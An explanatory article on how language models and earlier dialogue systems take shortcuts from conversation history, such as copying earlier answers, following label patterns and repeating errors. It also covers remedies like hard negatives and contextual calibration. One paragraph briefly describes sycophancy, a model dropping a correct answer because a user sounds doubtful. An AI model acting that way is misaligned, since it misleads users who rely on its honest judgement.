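# How language models use earlier turns of a conversation as shortcuts

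## What counts as a shortcut from conversation history?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use large language models, which are neural networks that compute how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the reply is complete. In a conversation, the text includes all earlier turns, including the model's own replies. The model needs these turns to follow the discussion, but it can also use them as a shortcut, by repeating an earlier answer, continuing a run of similar answers or building on an earlier mistake instead of working from the question just asked. Such an answer is often right, and then readers can't tell from the answer alone how the model arrived at it.

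### How a conversation becomes one text

Before the network runs, a small program called a chat template joins all the messages into one string. It puts markers around each message to show whether it came from the system (background instructions from the developer), the user, or the assistant (the model). The string ends with a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there until it produces an end marker. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on how developers train chat models, describes the result as a "single flat token sequence". *Lecture 2* of Lambert's accompanying course gives a small example. A user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the assistant answers "Oh just 6", and the user asks whether it is sure. When the model replies, its input contains the "6" as plain text, and only a marker shows that the assistant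 wrote it.

The network does not store the conversation between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that programmers send Claude the whole history with each request. An optional feature, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers instead. Programmers can also write the earlier assistant turns themselves. Many experiments on conversation history depend on this, because researchers invent the assistant's past replies and observe what the model does next. OpenAI's guide to conversation state likewise tells developers to append each output to the next input. When OpenAI's servers store the conversation instead, the company still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

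Many current models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes an answer, but this reasoning isn't always available in later turns. In the example conversation in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, inputs and outputs carry over to the next step, but the reasoning does not. The company's guide to conversation state describes a setting that lets some models read their reasoning from earlier turns as well. When the reasoning is dropped, the model has its earlier conclusion but not the steps that led to it.

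A model can also learn a task from the earlier questions and answers in a conversation. This is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without any change to the network's weights (the numbers that training sets). It came into wide use around the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Manning's chapter *Instruction Fine-tuning*. A few-shot prompt relies on this ability. It might show three film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth with no label, and the model supplies the missing label. A chat in which the model has already answered several similar questions has much the same form, even if nobody meant those answers as examples. Models can also pick up unintended patterns from examples. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), reports that if "A" appears more often among the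 example answers, models lean towards "A" even where "B" is right.

### The definition and its two tests

The word "shortcut" comes from research on neural networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses it for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. It does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but does no better than random guessing when position no longer predicts shape. Accuracy on the familiar layout could not have revealed the shortcut, because classifying by position and classifying by shape give the same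 answers there.

A history shortcut is reliance on a feature of the conversation history that predicts the answer but has no bearing on the current question. A common way to save money is to feed a model many items in one conversation instead of opening a new one for each. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, worries that a model reviewing code this way may not judge the eleventh piece fairly after answering "no" to ten in a row.

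Two experiments bear on that. In the invariance test a researcher keeps the eleventh piece of code exactly as it is and changes the earlier verdicts from "no" to "yes". The new verdict should not move. In the question test the researcher keeps the ten refusals and swaps the eleventh piece of code, say a sound one for one with a gaping security hole. Now the verdict should move. Write H for the history, q for the question and p(y | H, q) for the probability that the model gives answer y. The requirements are then:

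- Invariance test: p(y | H, q) = p(y | H′, q), where H and H′ differ only in something irrelevant to q.
- Question test: p(y | H, q) ≠ p(y | H, q′), where q and q′ have different right answers.

Both have precedents in earlier work. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a variable Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used similar ideas to build a testing kit for language software. Changing the city named in a tweet addressed to an airline should not change the sentiment score, and adding "You are lame." should not make the score more positive. One commercial product failed 20.8% of the tests with changed place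 names and 34.6% of those with added insults.

A reviewer that always answers "no" passes the invariance test, since editing the history never changes its verdict. Only the question test detects this failure. The opposite case is probably more common. A model can tell sound code from hopeless code after any history, yet some histories can make it more likely to answer "no" on doubtful code. Detecting this effect requires changing the history. Because models sample their words at random, a single changed verdict proves little. Temkit therefore ran every condition ten times and compared how often the model said "no".

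Language models are unusually convenient subjects for this kind of work because a conversation is text, so a researcher can write the same input under two values of Z. With ordinary data nobody observes both versions, which is why Veitch and colleagues had to look for indirect signs of invariance. It is still hard to change only one thing. Temkit built the histories from clearly good and clearly bad items, so a run of "no" comes with a run of bad code, and a middling piece of code may look different after ten bad ones for reasons unrelated to the word "no". Relabelling the bad code "yes" would create a different problem, because the history would then be full of wrong verdicts.

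Whether earlier turns are irrelevant depends on the task. Suppose the ten rejected pieces of code all came from one careless programmer. An eleventh piece by the same programmer is more likely to be bad, so someone betting on the outcome should take that history into account, but someone judging the piece on its merits should ignore it. The statistics are identical in both cases. Veitch and colleagues accept that whether a dependence counts as spurious is a judgement the analyst makes for a particular use. Any claim that a model took a history shortcut therefore includes a claim about what the model was supposed to do. Experiments are easiest to interpret when the instructions make that clear, as "Is this code production-ready?" more or less does.

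### Forms of shortcut

Answer copying is the simplest form, in which the model repeats an answer because it appears in an earlier turn. The model would be doing this if it defended its count of six helicopters only because it had said "6" before.

A model using a label pattern continues a regularity in the earlier answers, such as the ten refusals or a quiz in which the correct option has always been A. It need not repeat the answer to a particular question. Copying and pattern-following can therefore produce different answers. If the answers so far alternate between "yes" and "no" and the last one was "no", copying it gives "no", while continuing the pattern gives "yes".

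In a repeated error, the model carries over the content of an earlier mistake, such as a wrong assumption about a half-specified task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) studies tasks that users reveal bit by bit, and lists models' over-reliance on their own previous incorrect attempts among its explanations for poor performance. The final answer may change each time while the faulty step stays the same, so a search for identical answers would miss the repeated error.

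A model may also reuse a format or a procedure. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave models arithmetic problems one piece at a time and had them end every reply with either a number or a statement that they needed more information. At the last turn, when it had all the information, the small model Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more if it could see its own earlier replies, but answered if it couldn't. Asking had been correct at nearly every earlier turn, so it was an easy rule to pick up from the conversation.

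### What looks similar and is not a shortcut

A model often needs the conversation history to understand a request. "Make it shorter" means nothing without the text that "it" refers to. In a constructed example from *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a user wants a light laptop for travel, adds a budget of $900 and good Linux support, and then writes "Not that one." The last message contains almost none of the request. The invariance test does not apply here, because the earlier turns are relevant and the reply should change when they do. The clean-slate answer, meaning the answer a model gives to the same question without the earlier turns, is a useful comparison only for questions that can stand alone.

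Not every failure in such conversations comes from reusing old answers. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested multimodal models in conversations where they had to apply a question from an earlier turn to new material. Qwen3-Omni recalled the earlier question in 96.8% of probes but did the task correctly only 81.8% of the time. Restating the question raised accuracy to 95.2%. Neutralizing the earlier answers, so that the models could not copy their content, lowered accuracy for two of the three models. It should have raised accuracy if old answers were the main problem. The models seem to have more trouble applying the relevant part of the history than ignoring old answers.

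Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion, is a different influence. Temkit excludes it from the experiments by using prompts in which no user expresses a view, so the model can conform only to the assistant's own verdicts. The two influences can have opposite effects. When the helicopter user asks "Are you sure about that?", a sycophantic model drops the "6" because the user sounds doubtful, while a copying model keeps it because it is in the history.

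Length is a more stubborn confound. Models can lose accuracy in long inputs whatever those inputs contain, and any history makes the input longer. Şenol writes uₜ for the user's message at turn t and rₜ for the model's reply, and compares two inputs:

- Dialogue history: (u₁, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁, uₜ)
- Fresh prefix: (u₁, …, uₜ)

The dialogue history and the version it is compared with both contain everything the user has said, but only the dialogue history contains the model's replies. The dialogue history is also longer, and its messages are in different positions, so Şenol treats the difference in results as the net effect of keeping the replies and does not attribute it to their content. Experiments of this type, including *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), can show how much a model's replies hurt its performance overall. Comparing against a history of the same length with neutral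 content would better isolate the effect of what the replies contain.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) puts the same final query after four different histories: a full conversation in which a user had pressed the model on its answer, only the original question with the model's correct first reply, the question with the fixed reply "I have noted the question.", and no history. One of the three models, a small one labelled L3b, was right on 41 of 46 items with no history and on 42 after the neutral reply, so having an earlier exchange did not in itself lower accuracy. After the full conversation it was right on 16. That drop combines the effects of the user's pressure, the model's own replies under pressure and the extra length, so it should not be counted as a history shortcut. The short history with the model's correct reply is more informative because it differs from the neutral one only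 in what the assistant says. The other two models got every item right in that condition, as copying would predict, though they had missed only one item each after the neutral reply. L3b got 32 of 46, ten fewer than after the neutral reply. Simple copying does not explain this result, since copying a correct answer would have raised the score.

### Estimating how often a model copies

A rough number for the size of the effect needs only two accuracies. Suppose a researcher asks the same questions after two kinds of history. In one, the earlier answer happens to be right for the current question, and in the other it is wrong. Suppose also that in a share s of trials the model copies the earlier answer, and that in the remaining trials it works from the question and is right with probability a. Then:

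- Accuracy when the copied answer is right: s + (1 − s)a
- Accuracy when the copied answer is wrong: (1 − s)a

The difference between the two accuracies is s, the share of trials in which the model copies the earlier answer. If a model scores 85% when the earlier answer is right and 60% when it is wrong, then s = 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, and its accuracy when it works from the question is a = 0.60 / (1 − 0.25) = 0.80. Out of 100 trials, the model copies in 25 and works from the question in 75. It gets 60 of those 75 right under either history, while the 25 copies are right only when the earlier answer is right.

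Psychologists have used this algebra for decades. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, traces it to Larry Jacoby, who in 1991 proposed separating automatic from deliberate processes by comparing conditions where they work together with conditions where they oppose each other. The closest parallel is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the letters in a word that itself names a colour. Reading the word is the shortcut. When most of the words matched their colour, the estimated contribution of word reading was 0.56. It fell to 0.30 when most did not match, while the estimate for colour naming barely changed (0.84 and 0.88). That is encouraging for the method, because changing how often the words matched mainly affected the estimate for the shortcut. The same check would work on a model, by varying how often the earlier answers are right and testing whether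 s changes while a stays about the same.

Critics of Jacoby's procedure have mostly objected to its assumption that the two processes are independent. This is doubtful for language models too, since a model may copy more on questions it finds hard. The estimate of s is still correct in that case, because the gap still equals the average share of copying, but the estimate of a is no longer reliable. For example, a model might find half the questions easy, always getting them right and never copying. On the hard half, it might copy on half the trials and otherwise be right 40% of the time. The two accuracies are again 85% and 60%, and the formula again gives a = 0.80, but the model's real ability across all the questions is 70%.

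The formula also assumes that copying comes first and that the model works from the question only when it does not copy. The reverse order is just as possible. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets* uses equations of that kind for an experiment in which people see a face and then identify an object as a gun or a tool. The equations assume that bias determines the response only when deliberate judgement fails. Applied to the model with accuracies of 85% and 60%, they imply that it works out the answer in 0.85 − 0.40 = 45% of trials and that the history decides 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%, of the rest. The history therefore decides 40 trials in 100, compared with 25 under the copying formula. These equations suit questions with two options, and they attribute every error made when the history is misleading to the history, which surely overstates its influence.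 Both estimates come from the same accuracies, which alone cannot show which order is correct.

The most serious doubt is whether trials divide into those where the model copies and those where it does not. History may instead slightly influence every answer, and Temkit did find that the probability of a verdict shifts continuously. Imagine a model that answers each question correctly 74.5% of the time without any history, and a history that roughly doubles the odds of whichever answer it supports. Accuracy rises to 85% with a helpful history and falls to 60% with a misleading one. The model never copies in this example, so s = 0.25 does not describe anything it does, although s is still a fair measure of how much accuracy depends on the history.

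Asking the same questions without the earlier turns helps to distinguish these accounts, provided that conversation length alone doesn't lower accuracy. Uniform copying predicts 80% accuracy without the earlier turns, copying only on the hard questions predicts 70%, and the even nudge predicts about 74.5%. Telling these figures apart takes at least several hundred questions. Comparing the model's probabilities on each question is better still, because a nudge changes them differently from an occasional wholesale copy.

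## How did earlier dialogue systems learn to ignore the current question?

Between 2019 and 2022, before today's chatbots, researchers found history shortcuts in programs that search the web, answer questions about pictures, label emotions and drive simulated cars. One of the clearest accounts comes from conversational search, in which a program reads a conversation and looks for a web passage that answers the latest question. Kim and Kim (2022), in *Saving Dense Retriever from Shortcut Dependency in Conversational Search*, showed that such a program can often find the right passage without reading that question.

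### Searching without the question

Kim and Kim studied dense retrievers, which consist of two neural networks. One turns the conversation, including the latest question, into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each passage. The dot product of the two lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) is the passage's score, and the retriever returns the passages with the highest scores. In training, it has to score the right passage above the right passages of other conversations in the same batch. For a conversation X, a right passage p⁺, wrong passages p⁻ and a score s, the training loss is:

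- L = −log( exp s(X, p⁺) / [exp s(X, p⁺) + Σ exp s(X, p⁻)] )

The loss is close to zero when the right passage scores far above all the others, and the conversation history is often enough to achieve that. If the last answer was about Roger Moore's final James Bond film, the next question is probably about Moore or Bond too, so a passage that matches that answer has a good chance of fitting the question.

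Kim and Kim measured this by removing the current question. They first tested BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and needs no training. On QReCC, a collection of information-seeking conversations, BM25 put the right passage in its top ten for 65.1% of questions given the whole conversation and for 58.4% without the current question. They then trained a dense retriever on conversations that lacked the current question. It reached 46.5%, about 79% of the 59.1% that an ordinary dense retriever reached. When the top hundred passages were counted, it reached 85% of the ordinary retriever's score.

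These figures show how much the history gives away, but not that the ordinary retriever ignores the question, because the two are separate models with separate training. A breakdown of about 1,100 test questions is more informative. It gives the percentage of questions with the right passage in the top ten:

| System | First question | Topic changes | Topic stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever without the current question | n/a | 30.2 | 75.5 |
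| Ordinary retriever | 55.7 | 50.3 | 80.8 |
| Question rewriting, then BM25 | 56.1 | 52.8 | 65.7 |
| Retriever with hard negatives | 70.9 | 63.0 | 88.1 |

Access to the question added only 5 points while the topic stayed the same but 20 when it changed, so the ordinary retriever did use the question, though less than it should have. A much simpler system, which rewrites the question to stand alone and then matches keywords, did slightly better on first questions and changes of topic.

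Kim and Kim blamed the wrong passages used in training. These come from other conversations, usually about something else entirely, so a retriever can reject them by topic. The remedy is to add hard negatives, which are wrong passages that look right:

1. Train an ordinary retriever.
2. Run it on every training conversation and keep the 100 passages it scores highest in the whole collection.
3. Draw one of these at random as an extra wrong passage for that conversation.
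4. Train a retriever again with the extra passages.

Suppose a retriever reads only the history, and gives 10 points to any passage on the right topic and 0 to any other. With 255 wrong passages from other conversations, its loss is log(1 + 255/e¹⁰), or about 0.01, so training barely changes it. Adding one hard negative, a wrong passage on the same topic, raises the loss to about 0.70 because that passage also gets 10 points. The retriever can then reduce the loss only by using the current question to tell the two passages apart.

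Hard negatives raised the overall result from 59.1% to 76.1%. The gain was 15.2 points on first questions and 12.7 where the topic changed, compared with 7.3 where it stayed the same. Kim and Kim also tried hiding parts of the history during training, but this worked less well. Their method takes a lot of computation because step 2 searches a collection of 54 million passages.

Their worked example is less convincing than their totals. After learning Moore's age in his last Bond film, the user asks how many films he made in the role. The ordinary retriever returns a passage about Moore's age records, which counts as an error, while the improved one returns a biography, which counts as correct. But the passage about age records also mentions that Moore played Bond seven times, so it answers the question. Some other errors in such tests may be equally harmless.

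In *History-Aware Conversational Dense Retrieval*, Mo, Qu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate useful earlier turns from useless ones. They ran each search with the current question alone, then again with one earlier question and its passage added, and counted that turn as useful only if the right passage moved up the ranking. At most about 20% of earlier turns passed this test. In training, they used the passages from useful turns as additional right answers and those from useless turns as hard negatives.

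Mo and colleagues measured success by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right passage's position in the search results, here multiplied by 100. On TopiOCQA, a dataset with many changes of topic, their system scored 30.1 against 26.1 for Kim and Kim's method. On QReCC, where conversations mostly keep to one topic, it scored 48.5 against 47.3. But for these scores, Mo and colleagues assumed that the system had the right passage for every earlier turn. When they instead used the passages the system had found, its scores fell to 25.9 and 43.7, both below Kim and Kim's.

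### Pictures and passages

Visual dialogue, in which a system answers a series of questions about a picture, had a similar problem earlier. *Visual Dialog* (2016) compared how well people and machines picked the recorded answer from a list. People who saw the picture and the question but not the history ranked that answer in their top five 82.5% of the time, and they did better with the history. The history helped partly by providing ordinary context and partly by showing the answerer's style, which helped people choose between answers that meant much the same thing. Style predicts the recorded answer but has no bearing on the question, so even people benefited from something close to a history shortcut.

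*Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (2019) found that a standard model tended to rank "yes" highly if "yes" had appeared earlier in the conversation, even when the right answer was "no". The model also favoured answers containing "sink" because the history mentioned one, though the question had nothing to do with sinks. Removing the direct path from history to answer reduced such word matches only modestly, from about 5,200 to about 4,800, though some of the remaining matches were presumably legitimate.

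Many questions in this dataset could be answered with hardly any use of the earlier conversation. "Are they in pots?" does depend on it, because only the earlier turns show what "they" are. But *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue* (2020) points out that other questions can be answered from the picture alone, and it combines a model that uses only the picture with one that also uses the history. Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *History for Visual Dialog*, found that only a small part of the data required history, yet models that used it scored higher. They also found that the scoring method encouraged generic replies, so a higher score was weak evidence of better understanding.

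Question answering about written passages offered a cleaner test. In the QuAC dataset, one person asks about a passage without seeing it, and another answers by quoting from it. Chiang, Ye and Chen (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering*, trained a system named FlowQA on three versions of this data. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 64.4 with the full history and 54.1 with none. The third version left out the earlier questions and blanked out the previous answer, leaving only that answer's position in the passage. FlowQA still scored 62.4, so position alone supplied about four fifths of the benefit of the full history.

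This happens because consecutive answers tend to be close together in the passage, so Chiang and colleagues moved them apart by repeating a sentence between them. In one passage about the actor Gary Oldman, the first answer is a sentence on the Harry Potter films and the second is the next sentence, on *Batman Begins*. After the researchers duplicated the Harry Potter sentence, FlowQA and a second system, based on the language model BERT, both gave it again when asked for other interesting aspects. Across QuAC, both systems' scores fell to roughly the level of systems trained with no history. Like the network that told stars from moons by their position in the picture, these systems had relied on where things happened to appear in the training data.

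The usual way of scoring such systems hid another weakness, because it filled the conversation history with the human's correct answers. In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) replaced these with the system's own answers. F1 fell from 63.2 to 54.6 for BERT, from 64.9 to 49.6 for GraphFlow, and from 67.7 to 61.2 for ExCorD, the best of the four systems they tested. The standard ranking was also unreliable. It placed GraphFlow above BERT, but when people held conversations with the systems and judged the answers, BERT was right slightly more often (82.6% against 81.0%).

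Systems following their own mistakes explain only part of the drop. With ExCorD's answers in the history, 23% of the prepared questions no longer made sense. In one conversation, the questioner asks for a band's first song and then "How did it fare?", where "it" refers to nothing if the system failed to name a song. Li and colleagues used software to find and rewrite questions with lost references, but scores barely changed. However, the software missed more than a quarter of the invalid questions, and a wrong answer can also do damage by omitting information the next question needs.

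### Labels that repeat

Other dialogue systems label each remark in a conversation with an emotion, an intent (such as booking a train) or a dialogue act (such as asking a question). In *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding*, Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2020) noticed that neighbouring remarks often have the same label. This pattern was strongest in IEMOCAP, a collection of conversations performed by actors. In its test set, five kinds of repeated pair, such as "sad" followed by "sad", account for 68% of all pairs of consecutive remarks by one speaker. If a system knew the speaker's previous emotion, it could label the next remark correctly in at least 68% of these pairs by copying that emotion.

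The systems could infer the earlier labels from the words, without being shown the labels themselves. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by replacing up to 50 remarks on either side of the one to be labelled with unrelated remarks from other conversations. When the replacements had the same emotions as the originals, the F1 score (here a measure of correct labelling) fell only from 61.9 to about 60. When they had different emotions, it fell to 33.9. The system was evidently using the emotions of the surrounding remarks and very little of what people were talking about. It scored lower, at 52.0, on remarks where the speaker's emotion changed. Since the system also read later remarks, some of this influence came from text that a chatbot would not have.

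Other datasets gave different results. On MultiWOZ, where users book hotels and trains, unrelated remarks with the same intents lowered the score from 96.2 to about 77, so the content mattered there. Scores for intents and dialogue acts fell by only one to three points where a speaker's label changed. Scores were higher at such changes for emotions in everyday conversations and for the tactics people use when asking for donations. So repeated labels in the data don't prove that a system copies. Angry people also tend to stay angry for a while, so a system that predicts this is using real evidence, even if it relies on it too much.

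### The copycat problem

The most explicit analysis of copying comes from imitation learning, which trains a program to act by showing it what an expert did in each situation. Giving a driving program earlier camera images as well as the current one can make it drive worse, even though the earlier images help show how fast things are moving. Researchers had reported this for more than fifteen years before Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the cause the "copycat problem" in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*.

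In a recording of a driver waiting at a red light, the driver brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates in every frame after that. A program that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only in the frame where the driver switches to accelerating, so it does almost perfectly, even on recordings it has never seen. On the road, it can only repeat its own previous action, so it never starts moving. Wen and colleagues proposed two conditions for this problem: successive expert actions are strongly correlated, and the program can recover past actions from its observations.

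Their test for copying leaves the observations out. They trained a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine actions, first on the expert's behaviour and then on the imitator's. If the imitator's actions are easier to predict, it is probably responding less to its surroundings. The table gives the mean squared error of these predictions for five simulated robots:

| Task | Expert | Imitator with history | Expert's error ÷ imitator's |
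|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (× 10⁻³) | 8.60 | 1.07 | 8.0 |
| Humanoid (× 10⁻¹) | 6.93 | 0.18 | 38.5 |
| Reacher (× 10⁻⁵) | 1.46 | 0.32 | 4.6 |
| Walker2d (× 10⁻²) | 2.47 | 0.46 | 5.4 |
| HalfCheetah (× 10⁻²) | 9.81 | 2.97 | 3.3 |

Imitators whose movements were more predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn less reward, although predictable movement is not bad in itself and can simply be smoother. One walking robot fell because it kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and some HalfCheetah robots never started moving. To discourage copying, Wen and colleagues trained the program to discard information about the previous action unless that information also helped identify the next one. The walking robot's average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, still well short of the expert's 2,428.

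A second paper makes the reason for copying more precise. In Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, ε is the share of frames in which the expert changes action, and E is the training error of the policy that would perform best on the road. If copying costs one unit of error at each change and nothing elsewhere, training favours copying when:

- E > ε

If the driver changes action in 1 frame out of 200, a policy that copies the previous action has an error of 0.005. Training favors it over a policy that responds to the traffic light but has an error of 0.02, although only the second policy can drive. The paper acknowledges that this argument is not fully rigorous, since another policy may both drive better and have a lower error than copying.

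Results from a driving simulator fit this account. A program given only the current image and its own speed completed 42.7% of test drives, while one also given earlier images completed 33.0%. With the speed hidden, the first completed 9.2% and the second 25.7%, because the earlier images now supplied information the program needed. Giving more weight in training to frames where the expert's action changed raised the second program's success rate to 43.4% with speed and 36.8% without. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, instead trained the part that reads the history to predict how the action would change. They also stressed that copycats have low error on held-out recordings, so the fault is not overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples.

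### The common cause and its limits

In all these systems, the training data linked neighbouring turns. The next passage was on the same topic, the next answer was close to the previous one, the next remark had the same emotion, or the next action was the same. Whenever the link held, a system could do well without working out what the new turn required. Ordinary test sets had the same link, so the shortcut worked there too. The successful remedies penalised the shortcut more heavily in training, either by including wrong passages on the right topic or by giving extra weight to the turns where something changed. The explanation is less certain for "yes" answers in visual dialogue, since a model may favour "yes" only because it is a common answer.

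Part of this applies to general-purpose language models, because next-token prediction is a form of imitation learning in which people's writing supplies the expert's actions. Text is full of repetition, and the model reads what people wrote during this training but reads its own replies, including its mistakes, in a conversation. The rule E > ε also suggests that models are most likely to copy earlier answers when the question is hard and those answers usually remain valid. This prediction comes from robots and cars, however, and needs testing on language models.

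The comparison between these retrievers and language models has limits. A retriever trained on QReCC learns from one narrow collection in which staying on topic nearly always helps. A language model learns from texts in which answers only sometimes repeat, so its training rewards recognising which kind of text it is reading. It can also pick up a pattern from the current conversation that was absent from its training data, as with label bias in few-shot prompts. Ten refusals in a row may therefore affect a chatbot for a different reason than ten frames of braking affect a driving program, although inertia in language-model agents looks much like the copycat problem. Developers also train chat models further after next-token prediction, and rewarding correct answers can discourage copying mistakes.

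The methods also carry over only partly. Training a second large language model without the current question would be extremely expensive, and deleting the question from a chat usually leaves nothing definite to answer. The invariance test avoids both problems because it changes only the history.

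## How do models follow label patterns in worked examples?

Few-shot prompts make it easy to run the invariance test on a language model, because a researcher can reorder the examples or change their labels without changing the final question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, did this with GPT-3 and found that the order and balance of the labels strongly affected its answers.

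### Frequent labels and recent labels

The main test used SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, half positive and half negative. The prompt contained four examples, and the model's answer was whichever of the words "Positive" and "Negative" was more likely to come next. Reordering the same four examples could move the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%. With only two examples, the model scored 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive review first.

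Zhao and colleagues traced much of this to two biases. The model favours the label that is most common among the examples (majority-label bias) and labels that appear near the end (recency bias). After two positive examples followed by two negative ones, it strongly favoured "Negative" even though the prompt was balanced. After three positive examples and one negative, it answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time, so the last label had more influence than the three before it.

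That last result is hard to defend as sensible use of evidence, because the order of the examples gives no reason to lean towards "Negative". By contrast, if three of four examples are positive, positive reviews may be more common in the collection, which might justify leaning slightly towards "Positive" on doubtful sentences.

The same tendencies appeared when the model had to produce a fact, such as a person's place of birth, rather than choose from a fixed list of labels. It repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although a repeat was correct for only 24.7% of the questions. It overused the first two answers by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14 and the fourth by 16. On DBPedia, which involves sorting texts into 14 topics, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's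 topic.

They also found a third bias, towards words that are common in the training data. Without any examples, GPT-3 chose the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", though both were equally common in the test. The survey by Song and colleagues classifies shortcuts by where they come from. Instinctive shortcuts are preferences a model learns in training, like the one for "book", while acquired shortcuts come from the examples in the prompt, like majority-label bias. The survey lists recency bias as instinctive because the model favours the end of the prompt whatever the examples contain, but this bias fits neither group well, since the examples determine which label benefits.

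### Correcting the bias with an empty question

The biases mostly shifted all the probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability for most reviews, but that probability was still higher for positive reviews than for negative ones. Raising the cut-off for a positive answer from the usual 50% to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%.

Finding the best cut-off normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without any:

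1. Keep the examples, but replace the question with a content-free input such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability the model gives each label. Any departure from an even split is bias, since there is nothing to judge.
3. Divide the label probabilities for each real question by these numbers, and choose the label with the highest result.

If p is the list of label probabilities for a real question and p_cf is the list for the content-free input, the corrected probabilities q are:

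- q = softmax(Wp + b), where W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here diag(p_cf)⁻¹ is a matrix that divides each entry of p by the matching entry of p_cf, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. In the paper's example, GPT-3 saw one negative and one positive review and then gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose it gives a real review 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". The corrected scores are:

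- Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94
- Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10

The answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative", and softmax gives the two labels 46% and 54% respectively. In a two-label task, the method moves the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to the probability "Positive" received when the input was "N/A", here 61.8%. A review with a 70% probability of "Positive" would keep that label.

With four examples, calibration raised the small GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, scored 93.6% on SST-2 before calibration and gained less than a point, but its accuracy on news topics rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. Its score on the factual questions barely changed. The gain also depends on the content-free input. In a one-example test on SST-2, using "the" as that input raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, while using "the man." raised it to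 79.4%.

Contextual calibration corrects only the first token of a label that spans several. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Abbreviation", for which the method uses only "Ab". Using the method in a chat would also require measuring the bias again before every reply, because each turn changes the conversation history.

Calibration's success also suggests that the history slightly influences the model's judgement on every question, rather than replacing it on some. In the worked example, dividing by the "N/A" probabilities leads to the same choice as dividing the odds of "Positive" by 1.62. If such a simple correction recovers 20 points of accuracy, the examples probably shifted every answer by a similar amount. If the model had ignored some reviews altogether, changing the cut-off could not have restored those answers.

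### Examples with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that wrong labels did very little damage, even though labels have so much influence. They tested six language models, each with two ways of scoring the answers, on 26 datasets. Each prompt contained 16 examples, and in one condition every example's label was drawn at random. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even labels that were always wrong usually kept more than 90% of the benefit of having examples, though the classification performance of one model, GPT-J, fell by nearly 10%.

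Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the ordinary scoring method. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which labels exist and what format to use, and that the model then does a task it could already do. This fits with majority-label bias, because a model can follow how often each label appears without learning which texts go with it. Randomly assigned labels lowered performance even less when they appeared in their true proportions.

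Later work found that the averages had hidden large differences. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) fitted a straight line to accuracy as the share of correct labels changed:

- y = β₀ + β₁s

Here y is accuracy, s is the percentage of examples with correct labels, and the slope β₁ measures how much correct labels matter. Across 17 datasets, the average slope was 0.309, so making half the labels wrong would lower accuracy by about 15 points. On a hate speech dataset, the slope reached 0.815. The slope was close to zero mainly on tasks where the model did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels had little room to lower its accuracy.

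*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) looked at the probabilities models gave to answers as well as their final answers. Random labels in the examples made Llama 2 and Falcon models less confident in the right answer on almost every task they could do, even where accuracy hardly changed. The effect grew with the number of examples and was more consistent in the largest model. Min and colleagues had used 16 examples in most of their tests, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters.

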